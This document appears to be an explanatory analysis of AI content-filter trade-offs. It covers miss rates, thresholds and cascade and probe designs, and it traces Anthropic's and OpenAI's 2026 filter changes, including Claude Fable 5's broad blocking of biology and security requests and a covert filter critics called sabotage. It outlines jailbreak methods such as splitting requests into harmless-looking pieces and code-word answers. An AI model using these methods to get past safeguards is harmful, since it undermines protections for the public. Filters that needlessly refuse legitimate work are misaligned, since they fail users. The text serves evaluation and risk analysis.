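Some of the paper's experiments hold the false-positive rate fixed and count how many attacks the classifier catches, which directly measures how the limit on protection rises. Larger classifiers caught more attacks, as did classifiers with more training data. Adding examples generated from rules about harmless content was especially useful. It improved detection by more than 40%, probably because the classifier learned to give lower scores to the harmless requests that had kept the threshold high.

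A week-long public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test than the generated attacks. In it, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader showed participants when they were succeeding. A real attacker wouldn't have that help, but also wouldn't be limited to a week.

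### Reading the whole exchange

Further tests exposed two general weaknesses in the 2025 design. An attacker could split a forbidden request into pieces that each looked harmless, or have the model answer in innocent-sounding code words. A classifier that saw only the request or only the answer could miss either attack.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores each part of the answer together with the request that led to it. The researchers compared it with a rebuilt version of the old pair of classifiers, setting the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old design in 695,000 attempts and 2 in the new one in 226,000, less than half as many per attempt. The exchange classifier also refused about half as often on real traffic.

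A classifier that sees both the request and the answer raises the limit because it can separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones better than two separate scores can. Those scores don't contain everything that a reader of both texts would notice. However, the classifier used 50% more computing power than the old pair, and most of the later changes were attempts to reduce this.

### A cheap screen in front of an expensive classifier

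In a cascade, a classifier that takes little compute scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager. The first classifier can flag far more exchanges than a filter that refuses people directly, because most of its false alarms don't lead to a refusal.

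A weak classifier with a separation of only 3 would catch 39% of harmful exchanges if used as a filter with a 0.05% limit on false refusals. If it were used instead as a screen that flags 5.5% of harmless exchanges for a second check, it would flag 92% of the harmful ones. The invented classifier, with its separation of 4, could then judge the flagged exchanges.

How much this helps depends on whether the two classifiers make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, sets out the arithmetic. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

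recall of the cascade = recall of the screen × recall of the second classifier

false-positive rate of the cascade = false-positive rate of the screen × false-positive rate of the second classifier

If the two classifiers' errors were independent, the second could flag 0.91% of the harmless exchanges it receives and stay within the budget, because 5.5% × 0.91% is 0.05%. At that threshold it would catch 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives. The cascade would then catch 92% × 95%, or 87%, of all harmful exchanges, compared with 76% for the second classifier alone on the same budget.

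If the screen passes on every harmless exchange that the second classifier would wrongly flag, it removes none of the false refusals. The second threshold then has to stay at 3.291, and the cascade catches at most 76%. The cascade saves computing power but doesn't raise the limit. *Agentic Security* makes a similar point about giving one model two prompts, which it calls "one detector with extra latency".

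### Why the second classifier can't recover a miss

A harmful exchange that the screen lets through never reaches the second classifier, so the whole cascade's recall can't exceed the screen's. In the example above, the cascade would miss 8% of harmful exchanges even if the second classifier were perfect.

*WebOverlay* (2026) measured this outside AI safety, in a cascade for detecting pop-ups and similar overlays on web pages. It tested a detector that takes little compute as a screen for its main model, using 2,364 pages.

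| Screen's threshold | Pages passed to the main model | Overlays lost at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.9% | none |
| 0.20 | 88.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.30 | 62.6% | 21.0% |
| 0.40 | 46.7% | 31.0% |
| 0.50 | 36.4% | 39.8% |

Roughly halving the main model's work meant losing almost a third of the overlays. The researchers concluded that the main model should check every page when a miss matters. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) warns that a more accurate second model can't make up for a poor screen, and that the screen may get worse when conditions change.

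Anthropic's first cascade had a much better screen. The researchers set its threshold so that it flagged the "vast majority" of attacks from internal testing, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. They set the second classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when running alone. The cascade used less than a fifth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from a newer model and better engineering. Serious vulnerabilities turned up at about the same rate as before, but experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

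The only published description of that screen's recall is "vast majority." To count the cascade's protection in a risk estimate, an analyst would need the actual number, measured on attacks that the developers hadn't used to set the threshold.

A cascade can also screen by topic first. According to the Anthropic paper, OpenAI's version begins with a fast classifier that checks only whether the text is about biology. Topics are probably easier to recognise than disguised attacks, so this screen may miss fewer of them, but it also has to send every legitimate biology question to the next stage.

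### The 2026 system

For the final version, Anthropic replaced the separate screening model with a linear probe on Claude's internal activity. Claude produces that activity anyway while writing its answer, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. It scores the exchange continuously, so an exchange that looks harmless at first can still trigger it later.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two:

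final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier both output logits, the logarithms of the odds of harm. If the probe gave +2 and the classifier gave −3, for example, the final score would be −0.25, meaning the content is slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful. The paper doesn't state the threshold for escalation or for refusal.

Combining the scores raises the limit because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the invented service averaged the scores of two classifiers, each with a separation of 4. If their errors were independent, the average would have a separation of 4 × √2, or 5.7, giving 99% recall on a 0.05% budget. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the separation would be 4.6 and recall would be 91%. With a correlation of 0.8, recall would be 82%. Anthropic found that the probe's scores correlated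 less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that adding the probe helped more than adding another classifier.

Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the exchanges. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. The next table compares the paper's four designs.

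| Design | Computing power, old design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers (rebuilt) | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small model as screen | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing power. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker. Attackers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But if the system were exactly as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, that many attempts would find at most one serious vulnerability about half the time. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half the test questions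 since the first rounds, which makes the results harder to compare.

The last two rows show that the final system refused more traffic than the cascade it replaced, 0.050% compared with 0.036%, so it was not better in every way. Anthropic seems to have accepted more false refusals in order to use less computing power and possibly to make the system more robust. The probe on its own was also more likely than the classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests, so scientists may get more false refusals than the average suggests.

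### When an increase becomes a rate

Anthropic's summary of the new system describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original, which matches a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. The paper makes the same comparison and calls the 0.38% a refusal rate. But the 0.38% reported in 2025 was the increase in refusals when the filter was added. That figure leaves out conversations that the filter blocked but Claude would have refused anyway, so the old filter's own flag rate may have been higher.

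The two figures also seem to count different things. The 2025 figure is a share of conversations, while the paper defines the 2026 figure as a share of queries. If a query is a single message and refusals are independent, a rate of 0.05% per message would give an eight-message conversation a 0.4% chance of at least one refusal, about the same as the 2025 figure. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the 2025 system covered only chemical weapons.

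The rebuilt old design in the table is a fairer baseline. Its refusal rate was 0.073%, and the final system's was about a third lower, not 87% lower. That is still a good result for a filter that uses a small fraction of the computing power.

### Sending the request to a weaker model

A fallback makes each false positive less annoying to users, so the deployer can accept more of them, but it doesn't change the trade-off curve. Suppose users of the invented service find ten answers from a weaker model about as annoying as one refusal. A limit of 0.05% on false refusals then becomes a limit of 0.5% on unnecessary fallbacks. The threshold drops from 3.291 to 2.576, and the filter's miss rate drops from 24% to 7.7%.

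The gain depends on how often the weaker model helps with harmful requests. If it gives useful answers to one in five of them, the system stops only 80% of the 92.3% that the filter catches, or 74%, which is slightly worse than refusing outright on the smaller budget. A fallback therefore works better for harms that need a very capable model, such as finding new security flaws, than for harms that an older model could also assist.

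OpenAI introduced its fallback to GPT-5.2 for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. According to the *Cyber Safety* page, OpenAI at first mostly rerouted whole accounts rather than individual requests. Affected users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. Wrongly rerouting an account affects the user more than wrongly rerouting one request, which reduces the advantage of rerouting over refusing. OpenAI said it planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases.

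Anthropic also uses a fallback for Claude Fable 5, and the next section covers that model's filters and their changing scope. With Astra, OpenAI added another mild consequence. If its monitor for unauthorised actions by the model pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue. For developers who reach the model through other software, the task stops, so a false alarm at the same threshold is more disruptive for them.

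### Different rules for vetted users

Sometimes no classifier could decide correctly from the text alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from the code's owner or from somebody planning a break-in. Information about the user can distinguish the two cases.

When a deployer exempts vetted users, the classifier no longer screens the people whose harmless requests score highest. In the earlier example, toxicologists received 4,500 of the 5,000 daily false refusals. If the deployer verified and exempted them all, false refusals would fall by 90%. The deployer could then lower the threshold for everyone else until the total returned to 5,000, and catch more harmful requests without exceeding the budget.

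Evidence that an account is risky, by contrast, lowers the best threshold. Suppose some accounts on the invented service send harmful exchanges 100 times as often as the average. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false refusals, the best threshold for these accounts under the cost rule drops from 2.576 to 1.424. The filter would miss 0.5% of their harmful exchanges instead of 7.7%, but would wrongly refuse 7.7% of their harmless ones.

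OpenAI does both. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders had fewer refusals from classifiers, although requests for things like stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems remained blocked. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. In the page's example, each level allowed more of the same job. The standard model declined to write a demonstration of a published security flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote it but wouldn't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live targets and tested it on a local server.

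Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models. That August, OpenAI expanded the scheme under the name Daybreak. Its Blue tier removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests, and its Red tier gives access to specially trained models.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the effect of removing filters on a set of advanced and risky security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters and 2.0% without. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the retrained model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made little difference for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model itself refused nearly all of these requests. The set leaves out routine defensive work, where removing the filters may matter far more.

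An exemption also lets anyone who controls the user's account get round the filter, and a risk analysis has to record this gap. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use and requires legal declarations. Since September 2026 it has also required individual members to protect their accounts with hardware security keys. With Astra, it at first limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI would not widen access until it was confident in the model's calibration.

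OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of security requests from accounts it considers high-risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. If so, OpenAI has improved the trade-off between these two errors, in addition to choosing different points on it for different users. The overview gives no rates for either error, so the claim is hard to check.

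### Narrowing what counts as harm

A deployer can also reduce false refusals by covering fewer harms. Suppose the invented service uses one classifier for chemical weapons and another for biological ones. Each wrongly refuses 0.025% of harmless exchanges and misses 30% of the harmful exchanges in its own field. Of the 100 harmful exchanges a day, 60 concern chemical weapons and 40 concern biological ones, so the classifiers miss 30 in total.

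If the deployer drops biology from the policy, the false-positive rate falls by half, but the classifier is no better at detecting harmful requests. The reported miss rate is still 30%, because the biological requests no longer count as harmful. The number of harmful requests, as originally defined, that get through rises from 30 to 58, of which 18 are about chemistry and 40 are all the ones about biology.

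Narrowing the policy can be reasonable when the old one covered requests that did no real damage. But if a report gives only refusal rates, readers can't tell a narrower policy from a better classifier. Part of the drop from Anthropic's 1.74% to its 0.38-point increase in 2025 presumably came from covering only chemical weapons, although the figures don't show how much. A deployer can separate the two effects by running the old and new filters on the same texts and scoring both against the old policy.

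## The changing filters on Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 several times between June and September 2026. It published figures at each step, but readers can rarely tell from them whether the company had moved a threshold, built a better classifier or changed its definition of harm.

| Date | Change | Published about blocks and false refusals | Published about misses |
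|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with broad filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Filters fire in under 5% of sessions | Filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a hacking test |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged, by an unstated amount | One reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Rewritten biology rules, retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No rate |
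| September 1 | Fable 5.1, which may look for flaws in source code | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions for some users | Top marks on a test of harmful cybersecurity requests |

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones. An ambiguous request might ask for help finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could use but defenders also need to find. Anthropic wants its filter to block ambiguous and harmful requests. As a safety margin, it also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

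A company can widen the margin by lowering the threshold, which moves the filter along its trade-off curve. It can also write rules that make the classifier forbid harmless topics near the dangerous ones, which changes the definition of harm. Anthropic illustrates the margin with a boundary that slides towards the benign requests, which fits either method.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the score of every harmful text in the invented example by 1 standard deviation. If the threshold allows a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the miss rate rises from 24% to 61%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it rises from 0.9% to 8.8%, so the classifier still catches most harmful requests.

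Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far they get past this margin. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a probably harmless request inside the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak gets a whole class of it. At the end of June, the company considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor.

### The launch in June

Before Fable 5, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. One reason was a test in which the model underlying Fable 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a type of virus that carries gene therapies into cells. It outperformed specialised protein models, and the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

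This was a much broader definition of what to block, regardless of any change to the threshold. Even a classifier that made no errors would block a pupil's homework question under a rule that covers nearly all of biology.

Anthropic said that the safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate was measured in real use, so it includes correct blocks as well as mistakes. It is probably much higher than the rate for the classifiers described in the previous section, which flagged 0.05% of queries. If each message had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a session would need about 100 messages to have a 5% chance of a block.

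Besides the session figure, the launch materials include data on misses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports results for the filters on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a miss rate of 0.7%. On average they flagged an attempt after 27 turns, so the model had often done some work before the filter stopped it. The attempts were also undisguised, which presumably put them among the easiest for a cybersecurity classifier to recognise.

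Tests in which people deliberately tried to evade the filters did not produce an overall miss rate. In a bug bounty programme, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

When a filter blocked Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and users saw a notice about the switch. Developers using the programming interface got a refusal by default, but they could set up a fallback.

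One filter, which targeted requests to develop frontier AI systems, was invisible at first. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". By June 11, Anthropic had changed the filter to trigger an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. The change made false positives easier to notice and report, but not necessarily rarer.

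### Complaints and a 120-question test

Security researchers began complaining within a day of the launch. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), Valentina Palmiotti said that the model rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (cnBeta, 2026), a Chinese account of the same complaints, adds that another researcher triggered the filter by asking for a code review.

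It also describes the experience of Matt Suiche, a security specialist, who found that the filter treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work, though writing secure code is ordinary good practice for any programmer. The filter seemed to him to depend heavily on keywords. But he thought starting too strict and relaxing later was more acceptable than starting too loose.

These anecdotes come from people whose work lies close to the boundary, so they can't show how often the filter was wrong. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small self-published test, provides some numbers, although nobody appears to have reviewed it. It used 120 of the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, mentioned earlier: the first 15 in each of eight subjects. A script sent each question separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and recorded whether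 it returned an answer or an error.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable 5's filters. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to restore its stores of phosphocreatine, an energy source for muscles, after hard exercise.

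The filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, the gap that the test's write-up emphasizes could easily be chance. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten. The write-up is only partly right to call the blocks a misfire, because Anthropic said in August that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked on purpose. Under that policy, the classifier correctly blocked the giraffe question, though for a student the block was still a false refusal. Its errors were the four virology questions it let through.

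The chemistry result suggests that the new filter was much broader than earlier ones. In 2025, the *Constitutional Classifiers* paper reported a false-positive rate of 1.50% for one of its filters on the chemistry part of MMLU. The rate here was 60% on 15 college chemistry questions. The sample is tiny and the questions may not match, but sampling error can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

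The computer security result seems to conflict with the researchers' complaints, perhaps because exam questions usually test concepts, while the researchers were asking for help with real code. Anthropic had also weighted the training data for its cybersecurity classifiers towards long tasks in which the model acts by itself. Palmiotti's blog post fits this explanation less well, unless it contained the details of an attack.

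### Why an average below 5% doesn't contradict them

The filter blocked 36% of the exam questions but fired in under 5% of sessions. Half of the exam questions were in biology, chemistry and medicine, and the filter blocked 43 of those 60, or 72%. If those subjects had made up only 5% of the exam and the rest had been like the maths and philosophy questions, none of which it blocked, the filter would have blocked 3.6% of the questions.

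The next table applies this to sessions. The mix is invented, and the 72% comes from the test.

| Topic of the session | Share of sessions | Share of these sessions with a block | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, chemistry or medicine | 4% | 72% | 2.9 points |
| Security | 1% | 90% | 0.9 points |
| Everything else | 95% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| All sessions | 100% | 4.3% | 4.3 points |

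A security researcher on this service would find the model close to useless, while a novelist might never see a block. The company could still truthfully report an average block rate below 5%, mainly because few users work in the blocked fields.

Anthropic and its critics also disagree about how badly the blocks affect users. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than an outright refusal. In the 120-question test, however, blocked questions returned an error message and no answer from any model, so the effect also depends on which product someone uses.

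### July: one technique blocked, more coding flagged

Fable 5 had been available for three days when, on June 12, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep the model from foreign nationals. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case it had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier.

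Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't give the size of the increase.

The 99% covers a single technique that the developers already knew about and had trained the classifier to catch, so it isn't the filter's overall recall and can't predict how the filter would do against a new technique. It is also unclear whether the blocked answers were dangerous. Anthropic judged that the technique produced only routine defensive work from inside the safety margin, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The figure therefore measures how reliably the filter enforces its margin, which may differ from how reliably it stops serious attacks.

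Anthropic retrained the classifier for the July step, so the curve itself must have changed, even though the result resembles a move along it, with the filter catching more of one technique and refusing more harmless requests. The change may have been uneven, because training on one technique can improve detection of that technique and do little for others. To judge the trade-off, a reader would need the increase in false refusals and the change in misses across many techniques, and Anthropic's announcement gives neither. Anthropic does say that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

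### August: new rules for biology

On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's constitution (its list of rules), spelling out harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. Staff then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

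In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

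About misses, the announcement says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could serve good or bad ends. An 85% drop is compatible with very different changes in protection. Suppose the invented classifier had a false-positive rate of 5%, and the deployer cut it by 85%, to 0.75%:

- By raising the threshold alone, the deployer would increase the miss rate from 0.9% to 5.8%.
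- With a better classifier, whose average harmful text scores 4.8 standard deviations above the harmless average instead of 4, the miss rate would stay at about 0.9%.
- By removing school biology and everyday health questions from the list of blocked topics, the deployer might get the whole drop without any change in how well the filter detects weapons research.

Anthropic's account includes elements of all three. Its diagram shows the boundary moving towards the harmful side, Anthropic says the classifier has become better at subtle distinctions, and the new rules redefine what it should block. The redefinition probably accounts for much of the drop, because the launch filter had blocked almost all biology and most ordinary questions are far from weapons research. If so, the update may have reduced protection only slightly. A risk analyst would still want to compare the old and new classifiers'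 miss rates on the same dangerous requests.

The fallback model for blocked biology questions also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to the newer Opus 5 by August. Because Opus 5 is stronger, users lose less when a harmless question is blocked, but an attacker may also get more help than Opus 4.8 gave. Anthropic says, however, that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5.

### September: Fable 5.1 and the search for flaws

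Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and that medical and biology questions would have 85% fewer. The 85% figure probably refers to the August improvement, not a further one, since Anthropic says it deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

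ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives. That isn't the same as a reduction in interventions, which also include correct blocks. The difference matters because Anthropic also changed which requests should trigger the filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that anybody may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The filter still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers, who often don't have the source code.

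Anthropic doesn't publish what share of the security sessions stopped by the old filter were searches for flaws in source code, but suppose it was 50 out of 100 a day. Allowing those searches would halve the number of stopped sessions, even if the classifier were no better at telling attackers from defenders. To reach a 60% drop, the filter would then need to stop only 10 fewer of the remaining 50 sessions.

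Some of the improvement seems to come from fewer mistakes. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic to older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, which included work such as fixing known flaws and responding to break-ins. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Anthropic credits its revised policy for this reduction too, so it is hard to separate the effect of a better classifier from that of clearer rules. The company also says it kept a wider safety margin than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable of attacks.

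The safety margin also makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. In its posts of June 30 and August 7, Anthropic used the term for blocks inside the margin. The September card defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Read strictly, that definition excludes harmless requests inside the margin, because the classifier is designed to block them. A company that switched from the broad definition to the narrow one could report fewer false positives even if users saw just as many blocks.

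The September card does report on harmful cybersecurity content that the filters missed. Anthropic measured the share of harmful examples the filters flagged and says Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they score at or very near the maximum. The test covers the categories the new policy forbids to ordinary users, so it presumably excludes searches for flaws in source code. An automated attacker allowed up to 400 calls to the model per task did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

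Human testers found a gap that this recall score doesn't capture. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce known attacks and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic dismissed one because the model had only found and fixed a flaw, which the policy now permits. In the other 10, the testers split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions led to a working attack, always with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, so the added danger may be small. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped much, because each request was acceptable under the policy the filter applied.

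The dismissed case shows how the definition of harm can affect both error rates at once. Under the June policy, finding the flaw would presumably have counted as a minor jailbreak, as it did for the Amazon researchers. By September, the same behaviour could count as correct. A difference in jailbreak counts between the two months would partly reflect this change of policy.

### Whether the early release was worth the false refusals

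Anthropic defends the broad filters by estimating that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. This is believable, since the improved biology classifier arrived about two months after the launch. In the meantime, people who used the model for writing, mathematics or most programming got its full benefit. Anthropic also argues that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, which would justify many false refusals for each miss prevented.

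A biologist who got an answer from Opus 4.8 in June was also no worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, although the filters kept her from getting an improvement. This defence of the filters is weaker for a developer whose automated job stopped with an error, or for someone who had paid for Fable 5 without knowing that it would refuse questions in their field.

The critics' best argument is that the filters withheld the strongest model from security defenders and clinicians, whose work protects other people, while most other users had it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* accepts part of this argument. It describes Fable 5 as a first step that blocked security work with both good and bad uses, and sets out ways to give defenders specific results, such as a fix for a flaw, without direct access to the unrestricted model. Anthropic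 was affected too. Joseph Perla, whose firm routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

The early-release argument applies least well to the July classifier. The model was already finished and had been on sale, and according to Anthropic, the technique that the new classifier blocked gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. The classifier also flagged more of programmers' harmless requests. If the government would not have lifted its controls without the change, programmers probably benefited more from getting the model back than from any added protection against attacks.

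## What a stated miss rate must specify

Anthropic's filter for questions about nuclear weapons and OpenAI's filter for questions about biological ones have the same published recall, 94.8%. Anthropic measured its figure in 2025 on synthetic prompts, for a classifier that flags conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports its figure for a system that blocks answers, tested on a mix of real and synthetic conversations. Neither company published a threshold. A risk analyst who assumed a 5.2% miss rate for both would be treating very different filters as equivalent, without knowing how strict either was.

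### Why a bare number earns no credit

The argument against relying on such a number is short:

1. For one classifier and one set of test data, the miss rate depends on the threshold. The invented classifier from the earlier sections misses 0.9% of harmful exchanges at a threshold of 1.645 and 24% at 3.291.
2. A deployer can move the threshold without touching the classifier, often by editing one number.
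3. So a miss rate without a threshold describes the classifier at some setting, and nobody can tell whether that is the setting in use.
4. A risk analysis should lower a rating only for a safeguard that somebody can identify and check in the running product.
5. A miss rate without a threshold is therefore no reason to lower a rating.

Step 1 matters less for classifiers that score nearly every text close to 0 or 1. Step 2 fails when a vendor builds a fixed threshold into the product. In that case, the exact version number is enough to identify the setting.

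Some filters also have settings that aren't numbers. The second stage of OpenAI's biology filter, for example, is a reasoning model that sorts each answer into one of several threat categories and blocks answers in the high-risk categories. An analyst would need to know which categories it blocks, as well as the threshold of the topic classifier that runs before it.

Step 4 is a rule of good practice, and a team could still reasonably give an unidentified filter some credit, for example by assuming that it catches half of the harm. But that assumption would be the team's own, and the published 94.8% does little to support it.

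### Ratings in words

Whether detection is high depends on the threshold, so a team can't avoid the problem by writing "high detection" instead of a percentage. FMEA allows this wording, and it seems like a weaker commitment than a number, but it depends on the threshold in the same way.

O'Reilly's *Appendix 9*, a template from a book on process improvement, lets each team define its own detection scale. It suggests 1 for a problem the team can always detect, 3 for sometimes, 5 for half the time and 10 for never. The invented filter catches 99.1% of harm at one threshold and 76% at another. Both figures lie between "always" and "half the time", so a team could rate both settings 3. The share of harm missed could then rise from 0.9% to 24% with no change in the rating.

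Industrial standards don't close this gap. IEC 60812, the international standard for FMEA, covers all industries and leaves room to tailor the method, so it doesn't tie each detection rating to a measured miss rate. Car makers use a handbook from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA. AIAG's corrections to the handbook (2020) assign a detection rating of 7 to a new, unproven test method planned early enough for engineers to change the production tools before production starts. The rating depends on how far engineers can trust the test and whether its results arrive in time. Quality Digest (2020) calls the handbook's process qualitative and considers this an improvement over older occurrence ratings, which were based on failure probabilities.

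Those criteria suit tests that engineers run before a product goes on sale, but a content filter works while people use the product. The car industry's J1739 standard, from SAE International (2021), has a supplementary analysis for monitoring and system response, whose separate rating criteria seem a better fit. A team that wants to keep its 1-to-10 scale can also define the ratings by measured rates. For example, it might allow a 3 only when tests show that the miss rate at the current threshold is very likely below 2%.

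### What has to accompany the rate

A reader needs nine particulars to know what a miss rate describes.

- Threshold: without it, the rate could belong to a strict setting or a lenient one.
- Classifier version: the same threshold can be strict on one version and lenient on the next. The main model's version matters too if the classifier reads its internal activity, and OpenAI tunes such classifiers separately for each model. In August 2026, OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once in different products, so the model's name alone doesn't identify the setup.
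- Written definition of harm: suppose a filter catches 99 of 100 requests for help with weapons and 60 of 100 requests about research that could serve good or bad ends. Its recall is 99% if only the weapons requests count as harmful and about 80% if both kinds do.
- Test data and its date: a filter can catch every attack that people knew about in March and miss a method that somebody discovered in June.
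- Unit scored: suppose a filter misses 24% of harmful messages, each independently. Someone who needs one answer and tries ten times has a 94% chance of getting it. Someone who needs ten answers in a row has a chance of about 1 in 1.6 million.
- Action taken: a classifier that only marks conversations for later review may detect harm without preventing it.
- Traffic covered: a filter with a recall of 94.8% that sees only a tenth of the traffic catches about 9.5% of the harm.
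- False-positive rate at the same threshold: a vendor could truthfully advertise that the invented classifier can reach a miss rate of 0.9% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, although no single threshold gives both.
- Sampling error: a test with no misses means little after 30 examples and much more after 3,000.

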